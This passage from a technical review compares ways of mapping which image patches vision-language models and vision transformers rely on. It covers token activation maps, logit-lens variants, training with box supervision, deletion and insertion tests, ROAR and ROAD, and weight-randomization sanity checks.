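Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, provide the missing comparison with rollout. They start from a simple decoded map, made by multiplying each final visual token by the output row for a word the model has generated and setting negative logits to zero.

They noticed that these maps often highlight objects from earlier in the answer. If Qwen2-VL-2B describes a plate and then a fork, the map for "fork" also marks the plate. Their method, Token Activation Map (TAM), subtracts a weighted average of the maps for earlier words:

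$$\bar{A}_i = \Big(\mathcal{D}\big(A_i - s\,E_i\big)\Big)^{+}, \qquad E_i = \frac{\sum_k r_i^k A_k}{\sum_k r_i^k} .$$

$A_i$ is the map for the current word, and each $A_k$ is the map for an earlier word in the question or answer. The weight $r_i^k$ is the current word's logit at the position of earlier word $k$, with negative values set to zero. Earlier occurrences of the current word get zero weight, because otherwise the method would erase the object it is meant to locate. The scale $s$ gives the best least-squares match between the two maps, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a smoothing filter.

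Suppose the map for "fork" scores 3 on the plate and 4 on the fork, and the average of the earlier maps scores 5 on the plate and 1 on the fork. The best scale for the average is $(3\times5 + 4\times1)/(5^2+1^2) = 0.73$. Subtracting the scaled average leaves −0.65 on the plate and 3.27 on the fork, and the plate's negative score is then set to zero.

Li and colleagues call the subtraction "estimated causal inference", but it doesn't intervene in the model. It treats whatever a map shares with related earlier maps as interference. That can be wrong when two words refer to the same region. In "a dog with brown fur", part of what the method subtracts from the map for "fur" may be real evidence of fur.

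The filter sorts the scores in each 3 by 3 block of patches and gives the most weight to those near the median, which removes isolated bright patches.

To evaluate the maps, Li and colleagues had the model write a caption and matched its nouns to the names of labelled masks. They set the cutoff for each map with Otsu's method, which splits the map's scores into two groups with as little variation within each group as possible. Object IoU measures the overlap between the area above the cutoff and the mask.

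Li and colleagues also scored words such as "the" and "and", which should not correspond to any part of the picture. The function-word score is the share of patches that stay below the average cutoff for the nouns in the same caption. A blank map would get 100% on this score, so they combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

These are the results for Qwen2-VL-2B on 5,000 captioned COCO photographs:

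| Map | Object IoU (%) | Function-word score (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAM | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |
| Plain logit map | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 19.52 | 62.83 | 29.78 |
| CLIP Surgery, adapted | 15.69 | 63.82 | 25.19 |
| Layer-CAM | 11.43 | 84.88 | 20.15 |
| AttnLRP | 9.92 | 52.41 | 16.69 |
| Raw attention | 8.20 | 92.87 | 15.07 |
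| Attention rollout | 5.74 | 96.50 | 10.83 |

Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM are variants of Grad-CAM that use the gradients at individual positions, and AttnLRP is a version of relevance propagation for transformers.

The rows for the plain logit map and Grad-CAM are identical because the two maps are the same. Li and colleagues explain that Grad-CAM's weights here are the output head's row for the word. A gradient taken at the final visual tokens would be zero, since those tokens don't affect the answer. We saw the same equivalence for one version of Grad-CAM in classifiers, so the table does not test decoded maps against an independent version of Grad-CAM.

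The plain logit map has almost four times the object IoU of attention rollout. It also beats rollout on the other two datasets, with 17.85% against 7.21% on GranDf and 22.93% against 7.94% on OpenPSG. Raw attention beats rollout on all three datasets, as it did in the 2023 comparison on CLIP.

Otsu's method is poorly suited to attention maps. If a few attention sinks are much brighter than everything else, it tends to mark only the sinks and miss the object. Rollout's function-word score of 96.50% suggests that its maps contain very few bright patches. Li and colleagues don't report average precision, so we can't tell how much of the gap would remain without a cutoff. In LLaVA, the gap between the decoded map and raw attention was much smaller when measured by average precision.

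Rollout also favours early tokens in a language model, and the baseline description includes no correction for this. The result is therefore good evidence against using rollout in this form to outline objects, but weaker evidence that it ranks the patches badly.

Much of TAM's lead over the plain logit map comes from smoothing:

| Version | Object IoU (%) | Function-word score (%) |
|---|---|---|
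| Plain logit map | 21.23 | 51.93 |
| Subtraction only | 22.41 | 69.03 |
| Filter only | 24.82 | 43.34 |
| Both | 27.37 | 68.44 |

The filter alone adds 3.6 points of object IoU, compared with 1.2 for subtraction. An ordinary Gaussian blur does nearly as well as the new filter (26.56% with subtraction). Li and colleagues applied their full method to some of the other maps, which raised Grad-CAM++ by 2.8 points and Layer-CAM by 5.0. But they report no smoothed version of raw attention or rollout, which would probably benefit most from smoothing.

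The scoring also makes all the object scores a little too high. When an object's name has several tokens, Li and colleagues keep the token whose map fits the mask best, but in practice nobody could choose that token without already having the mask.

TAM also improved on the plain logit map in other models. Across seven versions of LLaVA-1.5, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL, it raised object IoU by an average of 5.0 points on COCO and 1.6 points on GranDf. These further tests did not include rollout or raw attention, so only the Qwen2-VL-2B results support ranking decoded maps above attention maps.

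Li and colleagues report results only for localization. They did not run deletion tests, arguing that hiding part of the image changes the text the model generates, so the original word may no longer appear.

### Qwen3-VL on COCO, scored by patch

Feucht and colleagues tested whether their verbalization lens improves localization over the raw logit lens. For each of 512 COCO photographs, they made a map for every labelled category present that had a single-token name, which gave 1,216 maps. As a control, they built their lens from random attention heads. All three methods take the highest probability over the layers.

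| Model and score | Verbalization lens | Raw logit lens | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, mIoU | 0.190 | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, average precision | 0.407 | 0.374 | 0.302 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, mIoU | 0.249 | 0.223 | 0.157 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, average precision | 0.463 | 0.462 | 0.224 |

The mIoU values look low partly because they evidently exclude the background. Only 15.7% of the patches lie on the object, so a map that marked no patches would score about 0.42 if foreground and background IoU were averaged equally. With foreground IoU alone, a map that marked every patch would score about 0.16, and the raw logit lens does no better than that in the 8B model.

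The chosen cutoffs help explain this. On the separate tuning photographs, the best cutoff for the random heads in the 2B model was a probability of about 0.00000005, which presumably marks nearly the whole picture as object. Marking everything can be the best choice when a map separates object from background poorly.

The raw lens looks better when measured by average precision. It scores 0.374, while a constant map would score about 0.16, so it ranks object patches above background patches much of the time. In the 8B model, though, random heads reach 0.302, so almost any projection built from the model's attention heads could achieve much of that score.

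The verbalization lens improves average precision over the raw lens by 0.033 in the 8B model and by a negligible 0.001 in the 2B model. It may help the larger model, but it is hardly better at locating objects in general. Its main advantage is that it makes early layers readable. Taking the maximum over layers hides this advantage, because the raw lens can then be scored on the late layers, where it works.

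Detecting an object was again much easier than locating it. With the verbalization lens, the highest score in the image separated photographs with the object from those without it almost perfectly at every layer. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model stores some information about the whole image in arbitrary visual tokens. A patch of sky could then decode as "dog" because a dog appears elsewhere in the photograph, which would help detection and hurt localization.

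The larger Qwen3-VL model localizes worse than the smaller one with both the raw lens and the verbalization lens. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models, where larger models tend to represent an object in fewer visual tokens, which improves precision but lowers recall. If so, a large model with a low IoU may encode the object's location as well as a smaller model does, but in only a few of the patches that the mask covers.

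### Maps that can depend on the question

LLaVA's visual tokens come before the question and cannot depend on it, so the decoded map for a given word stays the same whatever we ask.

Attention from the answer can vary with the question. The weight that position $q$ gives to visual token $i$ depends on a query vector from $q$, which can contain information about the question, and a key vector from $i$, which cannot. The gradient of an answer's logit can also vary with the question, because it passes through the positions that come after the image.

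Feucht and colleagues examined two of the attention heads behind their verbalization lens by prompting Qwen3-VL-2B with a cartoon frame. Both heads attended to the subtitle when the prompt was to transcribe the text, to a mouse when it was about the animal, and to a lifesaver when it was about the lifesaver's colour. The lens uses the weights of such heads but not their attention patterns, so its map is the same for all three prompts.

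Decoded maps can score only so well on questions with the same answer, because the map is the same for each question. Suppose a photograph shows a brown doll and a brown pillow that do not overlap, and we ask for the colour of each. If the doll covers 30 patches, the pillow covers 50 and the map for "brown" marks exactly those 80, its IoU is 0.375 for the doll and 0.625 for the pillow. The average is 0.5, which is the highest any fixed selection of patches can reach, while a map that changes with the question could score 1 on both.

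Phukan and colleagues tested ContextualLens on Qwen2-VL-7B and InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B, using questions rather than single object names. The method compares the visual tokens with the vectors of the model's answer. The questions came from TextVQA-X, which has 3,620 validation questions about text in photographs, and VizWiz-G, which has 1,131 questions from people with visual impairments. Both datasets mark the region that supports the answer.

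Phukan and colleagues report the grounding results as precision-recall curves. ContextualLens did better than the logit lens with both models on both datasets. The version that returns one box often had higher precision than any point on the patch map's curve, but it recovered less of the marked region. Its recall was better on TextVQA-X, where the best box often enclosed all the relevant text. On VizWiz-G, a small brown area may be enough to match the answer "brown" even if the annotators marked the whole object.

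We can't attribute all of this improvement to the question. The logit-lens baseline averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which works badly for names and signs that the model splits into several tokens. This could explain much of the gap on TextVQA-X. The comparison also didn't include an attention or gradient baseline, although both kinds of map can depend on the question.

The hallucination tests isolate the problem better, though they measure whether an answer is right, not where the evidence lies. Answering a question about an attribute, such as whether a person's hair is green, takes more than finding something green in the picture. On these questions, the logit lens had an average precision of 0.830 in Qwen2-VL-7B, barely above the random baseline of 0.812, while ContextualLens scored 0.911. For comparisons between objects, the logit lens scored 0.558, random guessing 0.548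 and ContextualLens 0.685.

ContextualLens doesn't always separate the objects either. In one example, Phukan and colleagues ask what an older boy is holding and then what a younger boy is holding, and the answer is "ball" both times. The second map includes the patches on the younger boy's hand, but also all the patches from the first map.

TAM's map can also change with the question, because TAM subtracts maps for earlier words in the question and answer. The visual tokens and the plain logit map stay the same, and the change comes from processing after the model has run, so it does not show that the model used different patches.

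### Training the map to find the object

*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* reports the largest improvement in a decoded map, but the researchers trained the model to produce it. The Logit Lens Loss, the box-based training described earlier, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\log p_i(w) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B^c|}\sum_{i\notin B}\log\big(1-p_i(w)\big),$$

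where $B$ is the set of patches that overlap the box, $B^c$ is the set of remaining patches, and $p_i(w)$ is the probability of word $w$ decoded from visual token $i$ at the last layer. The researchers added half of this loss to the usual loss for predicting the next word.

They trained on the RefCOCO datasets and general instruction data, then scored the maps on RefCOCO's validation phrases. The scores are cumulative IoU, in percent:

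| Model and training | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 59.4 | 48.7 | 49.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, with Logit Lens Loss | 67.8 | 58.6 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, original | 63.2 | 52.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1 | 53.7 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with Logit Lens Loss | 71.2 | 63.1 | 65.9 |

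The control is ordinary fine-tuning on the same data without the new loss. It accounts for 1.8 of the 8.4 points LLaVA gained on RefCOCO, so most of the improvement comes from the loss.

The improvement shows that we can train visual tokens to decode to the right word in the right place, but not that the logit lens was a good way to read the original model. The loss rewards almost the same thing that the test measures, so we would expect successful training to raise the score. An attention map trained on the same boxes would probably improve too, and comparing the trained decoded map with an untrained attention map would mostly measure the benefit of training on the boxes.

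The added loss also acts on the last layer's visual tokens, which the model doesn't use to produce its answer. The study's derivation shows that the ordinary loss has zero gradient at these tokens because the model predicts words only from text positions. The added loss reaches earlier layers through them, so it can affect answers indirectly, but the map can improve far more than the answers do. On yes-or-no questions about which objects are present, LLaVA's accuracy was 90.03% after ordinary fine-tuning and 92.40% with the added loss.

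LLaVA writes its boxes as text, and the share with an IoU of at least 0.5 on RefCOCO rose only from 52.90% to 53.95%, while the map's cumulative IoU rose by 8.4 points. We therefore can't use the map's quality to judge how well the model can report an object's location.

Token order makes the training task partly contradictory. If a picture shows two men and the phrase is "the man in the red shirt", the loss raises "man" on one of them and lowers it on the other. With a different phrase for the same picture, the loss can do the opposite. The visual tokens come before the phrase, so they can't encode which man it refers to. The model can still learn to place "red" and "shirt" correctly, which may be enough to distinguish the two men once we combine the maps.

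The study also includes a pointing test on 1,500 photographs from PixMo-Points, a dataset in which annotators marked the centres of objects. The training reduced LLaVA's median error from 13.60 to 9.21 pixels, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 12.95. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's median error fell from 7.07 to 6.30 pixels. The photographs have no known overlap with COCO, and the tested categories were not in the training set, so these results are decent evidence that the training improved the models' ability to point.

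The researchers measured the distance between the marked point and a pair of coordinates that the model wrote as text. This differs from the pointing game, which would use the highest point of the decoded map. A model could write accurate coordinates while its map highlighted the wrong patches, or the reverse.

Some of the higher scores in the study also depend on SAM, a separate segmentation model. The researchers used the decoded map to draw a box and gave that box to SAM, which outlined the object. This raised LLaVA's score on RefCOCO from 67.8% to 75.4%. Using SAM is a sensible way to get good masks, but the 7.6-point gain is weak evidence of the map's own quality.

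### Why these scores don't form one ranking

The untrained logit lens scores 0.161 mIoU in Qwen3-VL-8B, 21.23% object IoU in Qwen2-VL-2B, 54.26% mIoU in LLaVA, and 63.2% cumulative IoU in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Some of this variation may come from the models, but the tests differ in almost every other respect.

| Study | Images and words | Cutoff | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | One object per photograph, named by LLaVA | Value not given with the test | mIoU, presumably including background |
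| Li and colleagues | COCO objects that the caption mentions | Otsu's method for each map | Object IoU |
| Feucht and colleagues | Every COCO category present with a single-token name | Tuned on 128 photographs | Foreground IoU by patch |
| Phukan and colleagues | Answers to questions | Varied to draw a curve | Precision and recall |
| *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* | Phrases for one object | Mean of each map | Cumulative IoU |

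Counting the background has a particularly large effect, since on Feucht and colleagues' data it would give even a blank map more than twice the verbalization lens's score in the 8B model. Cumulative IoU favours maps that find large objects. Li and colleagues leave out objects that the model failed to mention, which are probably also harder to find in its visual tokens.

The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B show that comparisons can mislead even within one study. The Logit Lens Loss paper describes the model's original maps as sparse and confusing, and says the logit lens works less well in it than in LLaVA. Yet its original maps score 3.8 points higher than LLaVA's on RefCOCO. The example pictures may be unrepresentative, or cumulative IoU may not reflect failures on small objects. Average precision for each photograph would help distinguish these explanations.

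## Deleting and inserting patches to test influence on the output

Deletion and insertion tests change the image in the order the map ranks its patches and record what happens to the model's output.

### Computing the curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined the deletion and insertion tests in their usual form. For deletion, we run the model on the intact image and record the probability of the class we want to explain. We then remove the highest-ranked patches, record the new probability of that class, and repeat until no patches are left. The deletion score is the area under the curve of these probabilities plotted against the fraction of patches removed, and lower is better.

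Suppose we remove a quarter of the image at each step:

| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map's order | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Random order | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

If we join the points with straight lines, the area for the map's order is

$$0.25\times\Big(\frac{0.80}{2}+0.40+0.20+0.10+\frac{0.05}{2}\Big)=0.28 .$$

The same calculation gives 0.47 for the random order, so the map ranked influential patches earlier than the random order did. A single random order can score well by chance, so we should average several.

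For insertion, we start from a damaged image and restore the patches in the same order, and a larger area under the probability curve is better. The two tests can give conflicting results. Suppose a photograph shows two cats, and either one is enough for the model to predict "cat". A map that marks only one of them scores well on insertion, because the probability rises as soon as that cat appears, but badly on deletion, because the other cat keeps the probability high.

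Chefer and colleagues used a related pair of tests on a ViT-Base classifier and the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. Positive perturbation removes the highest-ranked pixels first, like deletion. Negative perturbation removes the lowest-ranked first, so a good map should keep the model accurate for longer. They recorded the share of photographs the model classified correctly and took the area between 10% and 90% removal. These are the results, in percent, for maps of the predicted class:

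| Map | Positive (lower is better) | Negative (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 |

A random order would give about the same area in both columns, and LRP comes close to that. Rollout does well even though it ignores the class, probably because most ImageNet photographs have one main subject. Ranking the maps by the gap between the two columns gives the same order as ranking them by average precision against masks, so for this classifier, the maps that better located the object also better located what influenced the output.

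Areas under the curve are comparable only within one model and one protocol. In the tests by Petsiuk and colleagues, Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.109 on VGG16 and 0.123 on the more accurate ResNet50. The lower score doesn't mean that its maps were better on VGG16, because a less confident model starts from a lower probability, which tends to lower its whole curve.

The RISE method covers random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, weighted by the model's score for each masked image. On ResNet50 it beat Grad-CAM on both deletion (0.108 against 0.123) and insertion (0.727 against 0.677). Because RISE measures something close to what the tests measure, its scores are a useful reference for how much a map that takes less compute could improve.

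### What to put in place of a patch

Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant value. They avoided blur for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred area contains from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred image, since a region restored onto a plain canvas has a sharp outline that can look like an object. For example, an oval region might make the model predict "balloon".

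We can also drop a patch's token entirely in a vision transformer, because attention works with any number of tokens. In one experiment, *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* dropped tokens after adding the position vectors, so each remaining token still encoded its position in the image. Dropping tokens creates no grey squares or false edges, though the gaps may still affect the output of a model trained only on complete grids.

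In a multimodal language model, the measured effect also depends on how late we delete the patches. *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* (2026) removed the same quarter of the visual tokens either before the language model or at one of several layers inside it. In one LLaVA test, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and changed probabilities for the first answer token was 0.000284 with deletion before the language model and 0.000081 with deletion at layer 8. Presumably, some of the deleted tokens' information had already passed to other tokens by layer 8. To measure a patch's whole influence, we should therefore remove it before the language model starts.

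Deleting one visual token at a time would take 577 runs for LLaVA's 576 tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) divides the ranked tokens into at most 20 groups, which takes at most 21 runs. It blurs the selected image regions, and in a second setting it also replaces question tokens with padding. A decoded map has no scores for question tokens, so only the image setting suits it.

The same protocol ranks tokens by the absolute value of their scores. This makes sense for methods whose negative scores mean evidence against the answer, but it could ruin a test of decoded logits. If the cat patches have a logit of 2 for "cat" and the wall patches have −9, the wall patches rank first. We should therefore keep the sign when ranking patches in a decoded map.

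### Which class or word to score

The target has to stay the same throughout a run. If the prediction changes from "cat" to "sofa" halfway through, we still record the score for "cat".

When the model is wrong, we also have to choose whether to make the map for its prediction or for the annotators' label. Chefer and colleagues tried both. Using the label improved the positive score of their relevance map from 17.03% to 16.04% and the negative score from 54.16% to 55.04%. The improvement may partly come from measuring accuracy. If the model mistakes a wolf for a dog, removing the evidence for "dog" can make the prediction correct, which worsens the positive score of a map that correctly located that evidence. To learn why a model made its prediction, we should make the map for that prediction and measure its probability instead of accuracy.

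Li and colleagues ran no deletion tests on Token Activation Map because a language model may write a different answer once part of the image is missing. Holding the text fixed avoids this problem. If the model wrote "a cat on a sofa", we supply "a" each time we delete or insert patches and record the probability of "cat" as the next word, even if the model would now choose another word. Petsiuk and colleagues used this probability to make RISE maps for a captioning model. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) uses a fixed prefix for deletion and insertion on object words in COCO captions, and scores the word's log-probability.

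Fixed text can keep a word probable even without the image. After "a bunch of ripe yellow", "bananas" is a good guess even if the picture is blank. We should report the score with the whole image removed, since the deletion curve can't fall much below it, whichever map is used to rank the patches.

The word we map can also differ from the word we score. If the question is "Is there a cat?" and the answer is "Yes", a decoded map for "Yes" would mean very little, so we would have to map "cat" and record the probability of "Yes".

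### The problem of damaged images

Deletion produces pictures unlike any the model saw in training. If the probability of "boat" falls after we grey out the hull, the model may have lost evidence for a boat, or it may handle large grey areas badly. Deleting patches in random order controls for this only partly. It leaves small holes scattered over the picture, whereas deleting in the order given by a saliency map usually removes a few large areas, which may affect the model differently. A better control is to use the order from another photograph's map, which removes areas of a similar shape.

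We can also give more weight to the first steps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image and stays close to it for a while, whereas insertion starts far from it. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* also reports results for small removal budgets, before the effects of large masks dominate. However, a small deletion may not change the output if the same evidence appears elsewhere in the image.

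*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a more thorough remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the highest-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The new model has seen grey areas in training, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image could not replace.

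Retraining for six maps at five removal levels, with three copies each, takes 90 training runs, which is infeasible for a model the size of CLIP. Retraining also changes what we test. Suppose the original classifier recognised boats by the water, and we remove the water because a faithful map highlights it. The new classifier can learn to recognise boats by the hull, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map scores poorly. ROAR tests whether the removed pixels held irreplaceable information about the class, but the original model may have used quite different information.

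The shape of the removed area can also reveal the object's class. If a map marks every boat exactly, greying out those pixels leaves a boat-shaped hole that a retrained model can learn to recognise. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) introduces ROAD, short for "remove and debias", which is designed to reduce this leak without retraining the model. ROAD fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise, so the edge of the hole is harder to see.

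ROAD takes much less compute than ROAR and keeps the original model, but it has to guess what to put in place of the removed patches. If we remove a boat and fill the space from its surroundings, we get something like more water, which might raise the boat score of a model that recognises boats by water. ROAD also works less well when most of the picture is gone, because few real neighbours remain to fill from. It is sensible to repeat the test with grey patches, filled patches and dropped tokens, and to trust a difference between two maps only if it appears in all three tests.

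### Class-space readouts in a classifier

*Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* ran perturbation tests on ViT-B/32 using a map that differs from an ordinary decoded map because its patch scores come from gradients. At each layer, the method applies the output head to the class token and computes how much the resulting score for the chosen class would rise if the token's attention to each patch increased slightly. It then sums these gradients over the layers.

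This map did about as well as Chefer and colleagues' relevance map and clearly better than a random order. Removing up to 60% of the tokens, lowest-ranked first, did not reduce the model's accuracy and sometimes improved it.

The same study tested linear probes, small classifiers that predict the image's class from individual tokens. The researchers trained one for every token position and layer, and ranked the tokens by how well the probes identified the correct class. In some layers the probes were more accurate than the model's own output head, but their ranking did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the model's decision. A token can therefore contain recognisable information about the class without being important to the output.

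This result should worry anyone who treats a decoded map as an explanation. But the probes lost to a gradient map, so we can't tell whether they lost because of how they were trained or because they don't use a gradient. To find out, we would have to rank the tokens by their scores from the original output head and delete them in that order.

A separate experiment shows why such scores could mislead. In the last layer of ViT-B/32, the correct class had the highest logit at 71.91% of object tokens and 56.24% of background tokens. When the researchers removed the object's tokens from the input, 38.68% of the background tokens still decoded as the correct class. Much of the "cat" signal in a sofa patch may therefore come from what usually surrounds cats. They also stopped patch tokens from attending to one another, and the share of all patch tokens that decoded correctly fell from 60.73% to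 0.12%. A patch's decoded class in this model therefore depends almost entirely on information from other patches.

### Grad-ECLIP against decoded maps for CLIP

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, ran a deletion test that does include maps decoded from CLIP. Their own map starts from the last attention layer, where the class token takes in a value vector $v_i$ from each patch. Let $o$ be the vector that attention adds to the class token, and let $S$ be the similarity between the image and the text. Patch $i$ gets the score

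$$s_i(t)=\Big(\lambda_i\; \frac{\partial S}{\partial o}\cdot v_i\Big)^{+}.$$

The gradient shows which directions in $o$ would increase the match with the text, and the dot product shows how far the patch's value vector points in those directions. The factor $\lambda_i$ accounts for how much the class token attends to the patch.

If $\lambda_i$ were the ordinary attention weight, this would be roughly the last layer's part of a contribution map, without the negative scores. Zhao and colleagues found that CLIP's attention weights are almost all close to zero, so they use a looser version, the score between the class token's query and the patch's key before the softmax, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the image.

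Setting every $\lambda_i$ to 1 gives something close to MaskCLIP, a decoded map that passes the value vectors through the later linear layers and compares them with the text. The test also included CLIP Surgery, rollout, raw attention, the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues, and a version of Grad-CAM that uses patch tokens from the second-to-last layer.

Zhao and colleagues used CLIP ViT-B/16 and ImageNet's validation images. They changed 0.5% of the pixels in each of 100 steps, so their curves cover half the image, and recorded how often CLIP picked the right class. Their overall score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

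Grad-ECLIP had the best overall score, and its difference from the other methods was statistically significant. CLIP Surgery did about as well on insertion but poorly on deletion. Zhao and colleagues explain that its maps give nearly the same high value to the whole object, so the first deletions don't target the most important pixels. Such a map can outline an object very well without usefully ranking the pixels inside it. CLIP Surgery's results fit a general pattern that *Making Sense of Dependence* describes, in which deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours maps that spread their scores more widely.

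With every $\lambda_i$ set to 1, the method did slightly worse than the full version but still beat the other methods, so the attention factor can't explain most of the lead over MaskCLIP. Vector length may explain some of it, because MaskCLIP's cosine similarity ignores length, while a longer value vector adds more to the class token.

Grad-ECLIP again came first on most measures in a test of how well CLIP could still match images with COCO captions. These results are decent evidence that maps that follow the path to CLIP's output are more faithful than maps that only compare patches with text. They don't cover the plain decoded map made from the final patch tokens, which is usually inverted in CLIP. Deleting patches in that map's order would remove the background first and probably do worse than deleting them at random, unless CLIP relied on the background.

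### Removing visual tokens from LLaVA

Neo and colleagues replaced selected visual tokens with an average token computed from 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They did this on COCO photographs with a single small object of the chosen kind and fewer than four labelled objects in all. An average token differs less from the model's usual input than a vector of zeros does, because its length is similar to that of real visual tokens.

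They then asked the model to describe the image, to say whether the object was present, or to answer an open question such as "What is on the bed?" The table gives the percentage of previously correct answers that became wrong in LLaVA-1.5:

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| On the object and next to it | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
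| Highest by integrated gradients | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Integrated gradients is a saliency method that averages gradients over a series of inputs between a blank one and the real one. The researchers applied it to the logit for "Yes" when asking the model whether the object was present. The tokens with unusually long vectors are background tokens that earlier work had linked to information about the whole image.

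Tokens for the object and its immediate surroundings affect the output far more than random tokens, and more than the tokens chosen by integrated gradients. This is good evidence that LLaVA takes information about small objects from the part of the image where they appear. However, the researchers' filter against guessing from the surroundings favours the object's tokens over any other choice.

The LLaVA-1.5 results for the first two questions also seem to come from only about 40 of the 4,318 photographs in the filtered dataset, because almost all of them are exact multiples of 1/39 and the rest fit multiples of 1/41. If so, the 71.8% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The results for LLaVA-Phi, a related model, fit a sample of more than a thousand in the description test and show the same pattern, with 82.9% for the object and its neighbours, 61.5% for integrated gradients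 and 8.5% for random tokens.

Replacing only the tokens on the object had less than half the effect of replacing both those and the neighbouring tokens. Some of the information about an object seems to lie just outside its outline. A map that matched the mask perfectly would miss those neighbouring tokens, so one that spread slightly beyond the outline could be more faithful despite its lower IoU.

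Neo and colleagues also blocked the position that produces the answer from attending to these tokens, without changing the tokens. On the open questions, blocking this attention in every layer left the model with 67% of its original performance, whereas replacing the same tokens made 86.7% of the answers wrong. Much of the information evidently reaches the answer through other tokens, so a map of direct attention from the answer position would not show it.

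None of these tests chose tokens by their decoded scores. The closest is a small case study of a picture of apples, where some background tokens decoded as numbers, possibly the number of apples. Replacing those tokens did not change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared in the logit lens afterwards. In this one picture, then, the readable words had no visible influence on the answer.

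Deletion curves that rank a language model's visual tokens by decoded score seem to be rare or nonexistent. This matters because people describe maps of these scores in causal terms. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), for example, presents Token Activation Map as showing the "direct contribution of visual tokens" to the generated word. The map uses the final visual tokens, which can't affect the answer, so a deletion test is needed to show that the patches it highlights contribute anything.

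This test would be fairly easy to run with the photographs from the ablation study. We could rank the 576 tokens by their decoded score for the object's name, replace the top 33 with the average token, and compare the damage with that from replacing tokens chosen by rollout, gradient maps or the annotated position. It would be better to include photographs where the model can infer the object from its surroundings, because in those a decoded map is most likely to mark the object while the model relies on something else.

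### When the model encodes the answer but doesn't use it

Veikherman and colleagues trained a probe that usually found the correct colour, material or shape in the visual tokens even when the model's answer was wrong. If LLaVA calls a red traffic light green, a decoded map for "red" may well still mark the lamp.

The researchers also added noise to the object itself, which raised LLaVA's error rate from 39.2% to 74.7% at the highest noise level. When they blurred everything except the object, the error rate fell only to 36.6%. The object's region therefore had a large influence on the answers overall, and distraction by the background explains few of the errors. The model can depend on the right patches and still take the wrong information from them, which a patch-deletion curve would not reveal.

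Their lower bound on the share of errors with unused evidence compares how often the probe finds nothing before and after adding moderate noise to the object:

$$\text{share unused}\;\ge\; 1-\frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing after noise})}.$$

In LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of the errors, and the published bound of 77.5% implies that this rose to about 69% after noise was added. The bound holds only if the probe misses absent evidence at least as often as it misses evidence under noise. This assumption could fail if the visual tokens for a stop sign decode as "red" only because stop signs are usually red. Noise might also stop the tokens from decoding as "red" by making the sign unrecognisable, so the comparison wouldn't reveal that the colour was inferred from the object.

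Making the model attend more to the object is often not enough to correct these errors. It corrected only 25.2% of those where the probe had found the right attribute.

For these cases, a deletion test should use two maps, one for the word the model gave and one for the correct word, and track the probability of both words as patches are deleted in the order each map ranks them. If deleting the patches that decode as "red" leaves the probability of "green" unchanged, the map shows real information about the traffic light that did not affect the answer.

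## Randomizing weights and labels

If a saliency map shows something a model learned, the map should change when we erase what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and found that some popular maps hardly changed.

### The two original checks

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights layer by layer, starting with the output layer and continuing until no trained weights remained. At each step, they made a new map for the same image and class. This cascade took 17 steps on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They also randomized single layers while keeping all the others intact.

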